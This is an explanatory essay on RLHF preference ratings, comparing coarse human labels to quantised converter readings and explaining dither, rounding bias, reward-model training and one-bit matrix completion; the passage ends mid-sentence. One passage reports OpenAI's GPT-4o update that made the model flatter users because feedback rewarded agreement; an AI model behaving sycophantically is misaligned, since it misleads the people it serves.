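# Whether added noise can make coarse human preference ratings more precise, and why it cannot remove bias

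## Coarse ratings and what they lose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Developers use it where nobody can write down in advance what makes an output good, as with a helpful answer or an engaging story. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. A rater only picks A or B after reading two responses, or gives a single response a thumbs up or a number of stars, so any finer judgement the rater formed goes unrecorded.

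Analogue-to-digital converters have a similar problem, because they round a continuous voltage to one of a limited set of numbers. Engineers add noise, called dither, to the voltage before the converter rounds it, so that the average of many readings is more precise than any single reading. Human ratings are also rounded, so deliberately adding noise might make them more precise too.

### Rounding on a five-point scale

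Quantisation is the rounding of a continuous value to one of a few allowed levels. Suppose a rater's underlying judgement of how good a response is, called the latent value, can fall anywhere between 1 and 5, but the scale offers only whole numbers. Responses with latent values of 3.2 and 3.4 both receive a 3, so the ratings don't show that the rater thinks the second is slightly better. The distance between neighbouring levels is the step, which is 1 here. The latent value at which the rating switches from one level to the next is a threshold, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 3.5.

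If the rater is perfectly consistent, asking again adds no information. The response at 3.4 gets a 3 every time, so the average of a hundred ratings is still 3.

Researchers who design questionnaires call this problem scale coarseness. Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper (2009), in *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, take the case of an employee whose trust in a supervisor is truly 4.4. Random errors push some answers up and others down, so asking more questions about trust brings the average closer to the truth. But rounding takes 0.4 off every answer, and more questions don't reduce that error. The employee scores 4, the same as a colleague whose true value is 3.7. Coarseness also distorts statistics computed from such scores. The same researchers calculate that a true correlation of 0.50 shrinks to 0.44 on five-point items.

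Repeatability is a poor guide to how much a scale loses in this way, because a rater can give the same coarse answer very consistently. In a 1971 experiment that Aguinis and colleagues review, Matell and Jacoby gave 18 groups of students scales with between 2 and 19 points. The number of points made no difference to how well the answers agreed with each other or with a later retest.

Offering more levels usually helps, though not always, and older psychological work suggests that people can make use of 20 or 25. Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016), in *Optimal Number of Choices in Rating Contexts*, simulated true scores on a 100-point range, reduced them to between 2 and 10 levels, and compared the resulting average with the true one. In one of their examples, half the true scores lie near 30 and half near 60, so the true average is 45. A two-level scale that splits the range at 50 puts the average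 at 50, an error of 5. With three levels, the thresholds move to about 33 and 67, the scores near 60 drop into the middle level, and the estimate falls to 25, an error of 20. The two-level scale does better only because its threshold happens to fall in a favorable place, so the loss depends on where the thresholds fall as well as on how many there are. Short scales also have a practical advantage, according to Ganzfried and Yusuf, because people find long ones laborious, especially when they have many items to rate and little time.

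### How developers collect preferences

The simplest coarse rating is a choice between two responses. Meta uses such choices for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators pick the more engaging of two responses from a character. Their choices train the reward models that supply the main signal for improving the characters. Arena, a public website, collects the same kind of vote from its visitors to rank finished models.

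Other developers ask raters how much better the preferred response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs of responses, each judged by three to five people. Raters chose among six answers ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a "slightly better" answer for each response in between. The developers kept the three scores that agreed most closely, averaged them, and rounded the average to the nearest whole number. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 2 average to 1.67, a finer value than any single rater could have given, but rounding turns it into 2.

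Star ratings judge one response at a time. A typical scale in Lambert runs from 1 for a very poor answer to 5 for an excellent one. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected absolute ratings from 25 independent people per response, an unusually large number, to study how closely models' scores match human ones on open-ended questions. Five-level ratings can also be assigned without users choosing them. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models that learn from ordinary conversations, with labelling instructions that sort each user's next message by how satisfied it sounds. A message such as "Okay, next question" counts as a neutral 3 by default, but the labeller may raise it to 4 if the preceding response was good or lower it to 1 if it was poor, and the rating then reflects the labeller's opinion more than the user's.

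A thumbs up or thumbs down is the coarsest rating of a single response. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT to the training signals for an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At Meta, Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would give a thumbs up, and used its predictions to select further training examples. The threshold between down and up doesn't have to be in the middle of the range. In earlier research that Ganzfried and Yusuf cite, people generally turned ratings of 1 and 2 into a thumbs down and 3, 4 and 5 into a thumbs up, so a thumbs up can cover anything from passable to excellent.

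### From choices to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single number, the reward. No rater ever writes that number down. Developers infer it from comparisons, with the help of an assumption about how choices arise that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are their rewards. The right side is the logistic function, written $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to every reward changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

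Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 higher than the other's and rises to 3.05 when it is 3 lower.

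This formula takes a binary choice as its input, so most of the detail in finer ratings is discarded. Lambert reports that developers usually keep only the direction of a graded preference, which gives "much better" and "slightly better" the same label. Anthropic's early work collected eight levels of preference and reduced them to two. Star ratings lose detail in a similar way when developers pair a highly rated response with a lower-rated one. Meta tried to keep some of the detail for Llama 2 by requiring strongly preferred responses to win by a larger margin, but dropped the margin for Llama 3 when the benefit shrank at larger scale. Thumbs ratings have no second response to compare, so Nie and colleagues fitted a separate model to the probability of the click.

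Discarding the degrees makes reward models measurably less accurate. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on directions alone and another on all the levels. On RewardBench, a test set of response pairs with known winners, the first made 433 errors and the second 282. RewardBench is an imperfect test because formatting quirks reveal some of the answers, as Wang and colleagues point out. The new method's advantage over older methods that also use the degrees is less consistent. On a second benchmark, RM-Bench, one version of the Llama 2 margin scored 0.657 and the new method scored 0.651.

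Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a more basic objection to comparisons. Suppose one model corrects a factual mistake on one prompt and a rival improves the style of an answer to another. Comparisons can establish that each change is an improvement, but a developer choosing between the models needs to know which improvement is worth more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only such comparisons can systematically find the model that people would most prefer. They propose asking people directly how large an improvement is, and they collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would be willing to pay for a response.

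### Rounding error, rater noise and bias

Rounding error is the gap between the latent value and the level the rater has to choose. It depends on where the latent value falls between levels. A value of 3.4 is rounded down to 3 and loses 0.4, 3.6 is rounded up to 4 and gains 0.4, and 3.0 loses nothing.

Rater noise is variation that averages to zero across ratings of the same item, whether by one person or by different people. For example, someone might give an item a lower score when tired and a higher one when in a good mood.

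Bias is an error that stays the same on average however many ratings a developer collects. In its account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users, OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. If most users reward agreement, collecting more feedback won't correct for it. Raters can also be biased towards whichever response they see first. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found an average preference of only −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. They did find that labels from one supplier's raters clustered around the firm answers at −2 and 2, while those from another supplier's raters peaked at 0. The second group may have had easier prompts, or the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, in which case the same latent preference gets a different label depending on who employs the rater.

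A standard formula shows what averaging can do about these errors:

$$\text{MSE} = b^2 + \frac{v}{n}$$

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. The bias of the estimate is $b$, the variance of a single rating is $v$, and $n$ is the number of independent ratings in the average. With a bias of 0.3 and a variance of 1, a single rating has an MSE of 1.09. Averaging 25 ratings reduces the MSE to 0.13, and averaging 100 reduces it to 0.10, but it never falls below 0.09, the square of the bias.

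The formula has two terms for three errors, and rounding error can contribute to either. When a consistent rater gives 3 to a response at 3.4, the variance is zero and the whole 0.4 error is in $b$, so repeating the rating will not reduce it. Unlike a rater's leaning, however, a small push can change this error. Raising the latent value by 0.2 would change the rating to 4. If random pushes put the value sometimes above the rounding threshold and sometimes below it, part of the error might move from $b$ into $v$, and averaging could then remove it. The case for adding noise to ratings therefore depends on whether noise can recover what rounding hides, and on what happens to the errors that raters share.

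### Where the comparison with converters is exact

A converter compares a voltage with a row of thresholds and outputs a level according to which thresholds the voltage falls between. Afsharrad and colleagues describe graded preferences in the same way, with the difference in reward between two responses in place of the voltage. The HelpSteer data have seven levels, including ties produced by averaging, and so need six thresholds. A difference beyond either outermost threshold yields "much better", and a difference between the two middle thresholds yields a tie. Binary choice has a single threshold, normally at zero. The mathematics is the same as for a converter, but the model fits human answers less closely. On 448 held-out comparisons, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time.

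The comparison assumes that raters have a stable latent value. An engineer can check a converter's reading against a known input voltage, but there is no known opinion to check a rating against. Lambert notes that preferences drift with experience and that the way an interface displays the options influences the choice. Ganzfried and Yusuf's model assumes a fixed true score for each item, though they acknowledge psychological research suggesting that people may have no such score in mind.

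A small experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) does not settle whether ratings reflect a stable latent value. Ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 34 of 46 cases where they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 where they had called it slightly better. A stable value with noise would produce this pattern, because noise reverses small differences more easily than large ones. But people would also produce it if they formed a new judgement each time, with more conviction in some cases than in others. The average of many ratings would then summarise separate judgements rather than recover a hidden value.

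## How dither recovers values smaller than one step

An analogue-to-digital converter is the clearest example of what dither can recover, because engineers know the true input. A converter with $N$ bits divides its input range into $2^N$ levels. *Uncertainty-Guided Live Measurement Sequencing for Fast SAR ADC Linearity Testing* (2025) defines the step as the range divided by $2^N$. Engineers call this step one least significant bit (LSB), because moving up one step changes the last binary digit of the output. A three-bit converter with a range of 8 volts has eight levels, one volt apart.

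Suppose the converter's levels are whole numbers of volts, the thresholds lie halfway between them, and the input is a steady 3.3 volts. The converter outputs 3 every time. Adding noise that never exceeds 0.1 volts changes nothing, because it cannot lift the input to the threshold at 3.5. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) makes the general point that when the noise is small compared with the step, all the readings are identical unless the input is close to a threshold. Averaging them then helps no more than it did with the perfectly consistent rater.

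### From one voltage to different readings

Dither makes the readings differ by adding a random voltage to the input before the converter rounds the sum to the nearest level. In this example, the voltage is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5. A computer then averages the outputs from many repetitions, each with fresh noise.

With an input of 3.3, the sum lies between 2.8 and 3.8. It passes the threshold at 3.5 when the noise exceeds 0.2, which is true of 30% of the possible noise values. The converter therefore outputs 4 in 30% of readings and 3 in the other 70%, and the average is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.3. If the input rises to 3.4, the share of 4s rises to 40%, so the share of 4s across many readings reveals the fraction that a single reading cannot show.

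The same thing happens at every input, and the proof is short. *Quantized Compressive Sensing with RIP Matrices* (2018) gives it for a converter that always rounds down. For one that rounds to the nearest level, take the step as 1 and write the input as $x = k + f$, where $k$ is a whole number and $f$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number is the same as adding a half and dropping whatever follows the decimal point. If the noise $v$ is uniform between −½ and ½, then $u = v + ½$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the output is

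$$Q(x+v) = \lfloor k + f + u \rfloor = k + \lfloor f + u \rfloor$$

The brackets mean "round down". Since $f + u$ lies between 0 and 2, the last term is either 0 or 1. It is 1 when $u$ is at least $1 - f$, which has probability $f$. The average output is therefore

$$(1-f)\,k + f\,(k+1) = k + f = x$$

The width of the noise matters. If the noise runs only from −0.25 to 0.25, an input of 3.3 gives a 4 in 10% of readings, so the average is 3.1, and an input of 3.2 never gives a 4. Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992) showed in their survey *Quantization and Dither* that with uniform noise a whole number of steps wide, the long-run average equals the input exactly.

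A single threshold is enough if the noise is wide enough to carry every possible input across it. The textbook chapter *Dither* describes a cheap 1960s converter that worked this way. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1 volts, the noise is uniform over the same range, and the device shows only whether their sum is above zero. An input of 0.3 volts gives a positive result whenever the noise exceeds −0.3, which happens 65% of the time. Scoring positive results as 1 and negative ones as −1 gives an average of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. The drawback is that the method needs many readings. Separating 0.2 volts from 0.4 volts by two standard errors takes about 180 readings of each, and designers dropped the method once they had converters with much less random error.

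### The price in readings

Dither makes individual readings less accurate. Without it, an input of 3.3 always gives an error of 0.3. With it, the error is 0.3 in most readings and 0.7 in the rest, so the root-mean-square error rises to 0.46. Averaging reduces this error, and with three or more readings the dithered average is more accurate than the undithered one at this input.

How many readings a measurement needs depends on the difference it has to detect. With uniform noise, a reading takes the upper of two neighbouring levels with probability $f$, so its variance is $f(1-f)$. That is 0.16 for an input of 3.2 and 0.24 for 3.4. With $n$ readings of each, the standard error of the difference between the averages is $\sqrt{0.40/n}$. Requiring the true difference of 0.2 to be two standard errors gives

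$$0.2 = 2\sqrt{\frac{0.40}{n}}, \qquad n = 40$$

Each input therefore needs 40 readings.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so four times as many readings halve it. Halving the error adds one bit of precision, because a converter with one more bit has steps half as large. *ADC Input Noise*, a guide from the converter manufacturer Analog Devices, gives the example of a 16-bit converter that takes 100,000 readings a second but has only 15 dependable bits because of noise. Averaging the readings in groups of four yields 16 dependable bits at 25,000 results a second, and groups of sixteen yield 17 bits at 6,250. Since each extra bit takes four times as many readings, ten extra bits would take about a million readings per result. The computer must also keep the extra digits of the average. Rounding it back to a whole level, as HelpSteer3-Preference did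 with its raters' average scores, discards the finer value.

Random noise requires this many readings mainly because its values vary by chance, and an engineer who controls the noise can avoid that. The source can step through ten evenly spaced values, from −0.45 to 0.45 in steps of 0.1. With an input of 3.3, three of the ten sums round to 4 and the other seven to 3, so the readings average exactly 3.3. Ten readings of each input are then enough to separate 3.2 from 3.4, where random noise needed 40. *Digital Dither*, an appendix to the same textbook, notes that some pseudo-random generators have this property over a full cycle, because they produce every value once before repeating. The spacing of the noise values limits the resolution, so the readings for an input of 3.24 also average 3.2. The input must also stay constant for the whole cycle.

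### Recording the noise and subtracting it

In the procedure so far, the noise stays in the readings and averaging has to remove it. Engineers call this nonsubtractive dither. In subtractive dither, the computer has a record of each noise value and subtracts it from the corresponding output. Lipshitz and colleagues credit subtractive dither to Roberts, who used it in the early 1960s to encode pictures.

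With an input of 3.3 again, noise of 0.4 makes the sum 3.7, the converter outputs 4, and subtracting the noise gives 3.6. Noise of −0.1 makes the sum 3.2, the converter outputs 3, and the corrected reading is 3.1. Over many readings, the corrected values spread evenly between 2.8 and 3.8, half a step either side of the true input. The error has the same distribution wherever the input lies, with a variance of 1/12 of a squared step. When comparing 3.2 with 3.4, the two variances add up to 1/6 instead of 0.40, so the number of readings needed for each input falls from 40 to about 17.

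The record of the added noise lets us distinguish readings that have the same output but imply different ranges for the input. An output of 3 places the input between 2.4 and 3.4 if the noise was 0.1, but between 2.9 and 3.9 if the noise was −0.4.

The midpoint between the highest and lowest corrected readings is a better estimate than the average, because the corrected readings spread evenly over exactly one step and those two show where it begins and ends. Using the midpoint, about nine readings of each input would separate 3.2 from 3.4. This only works so well if the input is otherwise free of noise. When the input has Gaussian noise, *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* finds both the average and the midpoint inefficient, and recommends estimators that combine the sorted readings in other ways.

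Some converters subtract the dither on the chip. *Internal Dither Improves High Speed ADC SFDR Performance* (Analog Devices, 2014) describes one of these, the 16-bit LTC2208. The chip generates pseudo-random numbers, turns each one into a voltage, and adds that voltage to the input. It then subtracts the same number from the result. Any mismatch between the voltage and the number leaves some noise in the output, so Analog Devices calibrates the circuit to keep the rise in background noise below half a decibel.

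Subtracting the dither is harder when recording and playback happen in different places. A sound engineer would have to send the dither along with the music or run two synchronised generators, and would also have to apply any edits made in between to the dither. For these reasons, Lipshitz and colleagues consider subtractive dither ideal in theory but generally impractical for audio.

### Why audio engineers prefer triangular noise

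Another disadvantage of uniform noise that stays in the signal is that the variance, $f(1-f)$, depends on the input. At exactly 3.0, the noise never carries the sum past a threshold, so every reading is 3 and the variance is zero. At 3.5, half the readings are 3 and half are 4, and the variance reaches its maximum of 0.25. The average is right in both cases, but in a recording the hiss grows and fades as the music moves between levels, which engineers call noise modulation.

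Adding two independent uniform noises, each one step wide, keeps the variance of the readings the same for every input. The sum of the two noises ranges from −1 to 1, and its distribution is a triangle that peaks at zero. With an input of 3.3, 2% of readings are 2, 66% are 3 and 32% are 4, so the average is still 3.3 and the variance is 0.25. With an input of 3.0, one eighth of readings are 2, three quarters are 3 and one eighth are 4, and the variance is again 0.25. Lipshitz and colleagues report that no other nonsubtractive dither keeps both the average error and the variance constant while adding so little noise.

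Lipshitz and colleagues also compared the kinds of dither in what they describe as informal listening tests, using test tones and piano and orchestral music that they had cut from 16 bits to 8. Without dither, listeners heard distortion. Uniform nonsubtractive dither removed the distortion but left a noise whose loudness changed with the signal. With triangular dither, nobody could distinguish the error from steady background noise, though the noise was somewhat louder than with subtractive dither. According to *Dither*, one of the first uses of triangular dither was in recording Fleetwood Mac's album *Tusk*, and those involved kept the method quiet for commercial reasons.

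Triangular noise has a smaller benefit for someone who only wants an accurate average. Separating 3.2 from 3.4 takes 50 readings of each with triangular noise, compared with 40 with uniform noise. However, triangular noise requires 50 readings of each for any two inputs 0.2 apart, whereas uniform noise requires 18 for 2.9 and 3.1 but 48 for 3.4 and 3.6. With triangular noise, a measurer can therefore set the number of readings before knowing the inputs.

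Triangular noise is wider than uniform noise, which causes errors at the ends of a short scale. The theory depends on the converter always having another level to output. If 5 is the highest level and the input is exactly 5.0, triangular noise turns one reading in eight into a 4, but the readings that should have been 6 come out as 5. The average is 4.875, and taking more readings will not correct it. Uniform noise one step wide avoids this particular error because it never raises an input of 5.0 above 5.5.

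### How much noise to add

Exactly uniform noise is easy to generate in software but hard to produce as a voltage. Eielsen, Leth and Fleming (2019) explain in *Optimal Quantiser Performance with a Small Dither* that circuits smooth the noise passing through them, which pushes its distribution towards the bell-shaped Gaussian curve. Gaussian noise is much easier to produce. It never makes the average output exactly equal to the input, but it can come very close.

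How close depends on its standard deviation, $\sigma$. Eielsen and colleagues derive an expression for the slope of the average output as the input rises. Integrating it, and keeping only the largest term, gives

$$\text{average output} \approx x - \frac{\Delta}{\pi}\, e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\Delta^2}\, \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the step. The second part is the rounding error that remains after averaging. It rises and falls once per step, and the exponential determines its size. With a standard deviation of a quarter of a step, the remaining error reaches 9% of a step, so an input of 3.25 averages 3.16. With half a step, the maximum is 0.2%. Because $\sigma$ appears squared in the exponent, each further increase in noise shrinks the error very quickly.

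Once the noise exceeds half a step, little error remains to be removed, and adding more noise only increases the number of readings needed. The table gives the largest remaining error and the number of readings of each input needed to separate 3.2 from 3.4 by two standard errors.

| Standard deviation of the noise, in steps | Largest remaining error, in steps | Readings of each input |
|---|---|---|
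| 0.25 | 0.093 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 67 |
| 1 | less than 0.000001 | 217 |
| 2 | effectively zero | 817 |

Telling the two inputs apart seems to need few readings with the smallest amount of noise because both lie in a range where the average output rises faster than the input. Their averages settle at 3.11 and 3.34, which are easy to tell apart but both too low. Inputs of 2.9 and 3.1 lie in a range where the average output barely changes, so telling them apart with the same amount of noise takes 56 readings of each.

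The best amount of noise therefore depends on the number of readings. Eielsen and colleagues calculated it by balancing the rounding error that remains against the random error that the noise adds. It is zero for a single reading, 0.37 of a step for 100 readings, and 0.50 of a step for 10,000. The typical error at those amounts falls from 0.289 of a step to 0.049 and then to 0.006. Attivissimo, Giaquinto and colleagues (2005) report in *Coupling Dithering and Static Linearization in A/D Converters* that manufacturers usually choose half a step. That amount of dither reduces the error only when there are more than four readings per result.

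An engineer who knows the distribution of the noise can also correct the remaining error. If an average of 3.16 can only come from an input of 3.25, the computer can replace 3.16 with 3.25. Eielsen and colleagues find that this correction improves the result when there are at least four readings, and lowers the best amount of noise to about 0.23 of a step. Less noise than that makes the result worse, because the average output then hardly changes over much of each step, and a small random error in it becomes a large error in the estimated input.

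Many converters need no added noise, because their own circuits produce enough. Analog Devices recommends checking this by holding the input steady and plotting the outputs. If the outputs fall on more than one level, averaging them can recover some of the detail between levels without added noise.

### What dither does for linearity

Dither can improve a converter's linearity as well as its resolution. A perfectly linear converter's graph of output against input would be a straight line. Even an ideal real converter's graph is a staircase, but the proof above shows that uniform dither turns it into a straight line on average. This is why Lipshitz and colleagues say that the dither has linearised the converter. The common summary that dither improves resolution but not linearity is therefore only partly true. It holds for some of the errors that manufacturing adds to the staircase, but not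 for all of them.

Manufacturing errors shift thresholds from their ideal positions. Differential nonlinearity (DNL) measures how uneven the steps are by subtracting one LSB from the width of each level. Suppose the threshold between 3 and 4 is at 3.7 instead of 3.5, while its neighbours are correct. Level 3 is then 1.2 LSB wide and level 4 only 0.8, so their DNL is 0.2 and −0.2. Integral nonlinearity (INL) measures how far each threshold is from its ideal position, after correcting for a constant offset and an error in overall scale. It is the running total of the DNL, so here it is 0.2 at the displaced threshold and zero at the next one.

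Dither one step wide does not correct the displaced threshold. An input of 3.3 gives a 4 only when the noise exceeds 0.4, so the average is 3.1, which is 0.2 too low. Noise spread uniformly over ten steps reduces the error to 0.02, because the displacement changes the output only when the input plus the noise falls between 3.5 and 3.7, which happens in one reading in fifty. In general, the error in the average is the mean displacement of the thresholds that the noise covers, so the errors largely cancel if some thresholds are too high and others too low.

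Analog Devices used this effect in the AD6645, a 14-bit converter introduced in 2000. The converter works in three stages, and its only significant DNL errors occur at the 32 decision points of the first stage, which are 512 LSB apart. Experiments showed that the best dither spanned about two of those gaps, or 1,024 LSB peak to peak, with a standard deviation of about 155 LSB. That is hundreds of times the noise needed to remove ordinary rounding error. The engineers confined the noise to frequencies that the signal did not use so they could filter it out afterwards.

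They judged the result by the converter's spurious-free dynamic range, which compares the signal with the strongest false tone in the output. Uneven steps create such tones because a repeating signal crosses the same faulty thresholds in every cycle. Dither raised this range from 92 to 108 decibels relative to full scale, so the strongest false tone shrank to about a sixth of its former amplitude. The test signal was small, and Analog Devices warns that for signals close to the converter's full range, INL may become the limiting error, which dither will not reduce. Dither also does not correct distortion in the amplifier that feeds the converter.

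Dither can leave INL almost unchanged because neighbouring thresholds often have nearly the same error. Take a converter with 256 levels whose thresholds are correct at both ends of the range but increasingly too high towards the middle, where the error reaches three steps. An input of 128 produces a reading of about 125. Dither one step wide smooths out the steps, but the average is still 125, and taking a million readings only measures that wrong value more precisely. Widening the noise to ten steps reduces the error by less than 0.002 of a step, because the thresholds it covers are all about three steps too high. Even noise as wide as half the converter's range would leave an error of 2.75 steps, and it would take about 16,000 readings to reduce the random error it added to the size of ordinary rounding error.

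Whether dither removes an error therefore depends on how far the error extends compared with the width of the noise. *Calibration of an Analog-to-Digital Conversion Nonlinearity in JWST/NIRISS* (2026) describes an intermediate case, an error in one of the James Webb Space Telescope's instruments that repeated every 1,024 counts of raw data in every pixel. Because the error repeated in counts, at a power of two, it suggested a fault in the converter rather than an effect of the sky or the optics. Noise a few counts wide would barely reduce such an error, whereas uniform noise 1,024 counts wide would average over a whole cycle.

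Attivissimo and colleagues express the limit in a formula. When the dither is strong enough to randomise the rounding error, the mean squared error of an average of $N$ readings is approximately

$$\overline{\text{INL}^2} + \frac{\sigma^2 + 1/12}{N}$$

with all quantities in LSB. The first term is the average squared INL over the converter's range. It corresponds to the squared bias in the formula for averaged ratings, and the number of readings does not affect it. To test the formula, Attivissimo and colleagues simulated an eight-bit converter with the measured nonlinearity of a real digital oscilloscope, whose largest errors were about half a step. Noise of 0.5 LSB and of 1 LSB both failed to produce the steady gain in precision that an ideal converter would show. The results were slightly better than predicted, because the dither smoothed the INL a little.

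The precision kept rising only when each output was also corrected using a table of the converter's measured thresholds. The remaining errors were small and irregular, so wider noise could average them out. With 131,072 readings per result, dither of 0.5 LSB gave 11.9 effective bits and dither of 1.4 LSB gave 13.9.

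## Why the noise must come before the rounding

A dithered converter adds noise to the voltage before rounding it. Developers of reward models, however, usually start with labels that have already been rounded. Adding random numbers to those labels would be much cheaper than going back to the raters, but it cannot restore the distinctions that rounding has removed.

Suppose a perfectly consistent rater has latent values of 3.2 for one response and 3.4 for another, and rounds both to 3. A developer makes many copies of each label and adds noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Both sets of results are then spread evenly between 2.5 and 3.5, with an average of 3. If the same noise had been added to the latent values before rounding, 20% of the first response's ratings and 40% of the second's would have been 4s.

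### The data-processing inequality

Information theorists have a general result that covers this case, the data-processing inequality. Let $X$ be the latent value, $Y$ the recorded label, and $Z$ whatever a developer makes from the label, with or without random numbers. If the developer doesn't consult $X$ again, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In plain words, processing a label cannot make it more informative about the judgement behind it.

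For the two 3s, the proof takes one line. The probability of any processed value $z$, given a latent value $x$, is

$$P(z \mid x) = \sum_y P(z \mid y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

Latent values of 3.2 and 3.4 both always give $y = 3$, so the right-hand side is the same for both. Noise added after rounding can't change this, because it affects only $P(z \mid y)$. A second opinion or the text of the response could still distinguish the two values, because either would add evidence about quality, which random noise does not.

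Adding noise after the rounding also makes responses harder to tell apart when the labels already vary. If 20% of the first response's labels and 40% of the second's are 4s, 40 labels of each are enough to tell the responses apart, as with the dithered converter. Adding uniform noise one step wide to the finished labels leaves the averages unchanged but raises the variance, so 57 labels of each are needed.

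Some datasets involve more than one rounding. HelpSteer3, for example, rounded the average of scores that its raters had already rounded. Adding dither to an average of 1.67 before the second rounding would have preserved the fraction on average over many pairs. It would still have come too late to affect the raters' own rounding, and storing 1.67 would have been simpler.

### Recovering a table of ratings from plus and minus signs

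*1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) contains the clearest theorem about noise added before rounding. The setting is a table of ratings with a row for each viewer and a column for each film. Every cell has a latent value, positive if the viewer likes the film and negative if not. The researchers see only the signs of some of these values and want to estimate the values themselves.

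This would not work if the cells were unrelated, so they assume that the table has low rank. In a table of rank one, each viewer and each film has a single number, and the latent value in a cell is the product of the two. A table of rank $r$ is the sum of $r$ such tables, each of which might correspond to a dimension of taste, such as a liking for violence or romance.

Without noise, even a complete set of signs from a rank-one table does not determine the latent values. Suppose Ann's number is 1, Ben's is 2, and two films have the numbers 1 and −3. Ann's latent values are then 1 and −3, and Ben's are 2 and −6. If Ann's number were instead 5, Ben's 0.1, and the films' 0.2 and −1, Ann's values would be 1 and −5, and Ben's would be 0.02 and −0.1. Both tables have the same signs, although Ben feels more strongly than Ann in the first and hardly cares in the second. Any other numbers with the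 same signs would also fit, and adding more films would not help.

Adding noise before taking the sign makes the two tables distinguishable. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 added to each latent value, Ben's sign for the first film is positive 98% of the time in the first table and 51% of the time in the second. A converter would need repeated readings to measure such a percentage, but here each cell supplies at most one sign. The low rank makes up for this because Ben's number enters every cell in his row, so his signs for hundreds of films together show whether he has firm tastes or his signs are nearly random.

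Davenport and colleagues prove that the method works when the noise has a known distribution of a suitable kind, such as the Gaussian or the logistic, and no latent value exceeds some limit $\alpha$ in size. For a table with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, and $n$ signs from randomly chosen cells, the mean squared error per cell is very likely to satisfy

$$\text{MSE} \le C\sqrt{\frac{r(d_1+d_2)}{n}}$$

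once $n$ is large enough. The number of signs needed therefore grows with the number of rows and columns, and not with the much larger number of cells.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\alpha = 1$, the factor $C$ is proportional to $(1+\sigma)\,e^{1/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is about 3,700 when $\sigma$ is 0.25, 11 when it is 0.5, 3.3 when it is 1, and 3.4 when it is 2. A simulation showed the same pattern. The researchers generated rank-one tables with 500 rows and 500 columns, added Gaussian noise, and kept the signs of 15% of the cells. The estimates were poor when the noise was so small that it rarely changed a sign, and also when it was so large that each sign was nearly random.

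They also show that rounding to a single bit loses little accuracy when the noise is about as large as the latent values. Even a method that used the unrounded numbers could improve on their error bound by no more than a constant factor. But those unrounded numbers contain the same noise, so the result does not mean that a noisy sign is as good as the latent value.

### The film-rating experiment

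Davenport and colleagues then tried their method on 100,000 real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service, where 1,000 users had rated 1,700 films on a scale from 1 to 5. The overall average was about 3.5, so they replaced each 4 or 5 with a positive sign and each lower rating with a negative one. They fitted the one-bit model to 95,000 of these signs and used it to predict the other 5,000. For comparison, they applied a standard method for completing tables to the original ratings and checked whether its predictions fell on the correct side of the average.

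The one-bit model was right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the standard method. It also did better at every level of the original scale. For films that users had rated 5, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the standard method. For films rated 3, which is close to the average, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 44%.

This experiment tests one-bit modelling of real ratings, not dither, because nobody added noise. The model assumed that the users' own choices contained logistic noise, as Bradley and Terry assume for comparisons. The experiment also measures only whether the predicted sign was correct, because the users' latent values are unknown.

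The signs were computed from the five-level ratings, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the users' opinions than the ratings do. The standard method made poor use of the ratings. Davenport and colleagues suggest that it lost accuracy by forcing its predictions close to 1 or 5 when a user's real enthusiasm might extend beyond the ends of the scale. A model with a threshold between each pair of adjacent levels, like the one that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted to graded preferences, would avoid that problem without discarding the levels.

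### Separating dither from other noise

Davenport and colleagues rely on noise that is already in the data, and their method needs to know its distribution. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization*, add dither of their own, which lets them cope with other noise whose distribution is unknown. They distinguish three places where randomness can enter. Put together, these give an observed sign of

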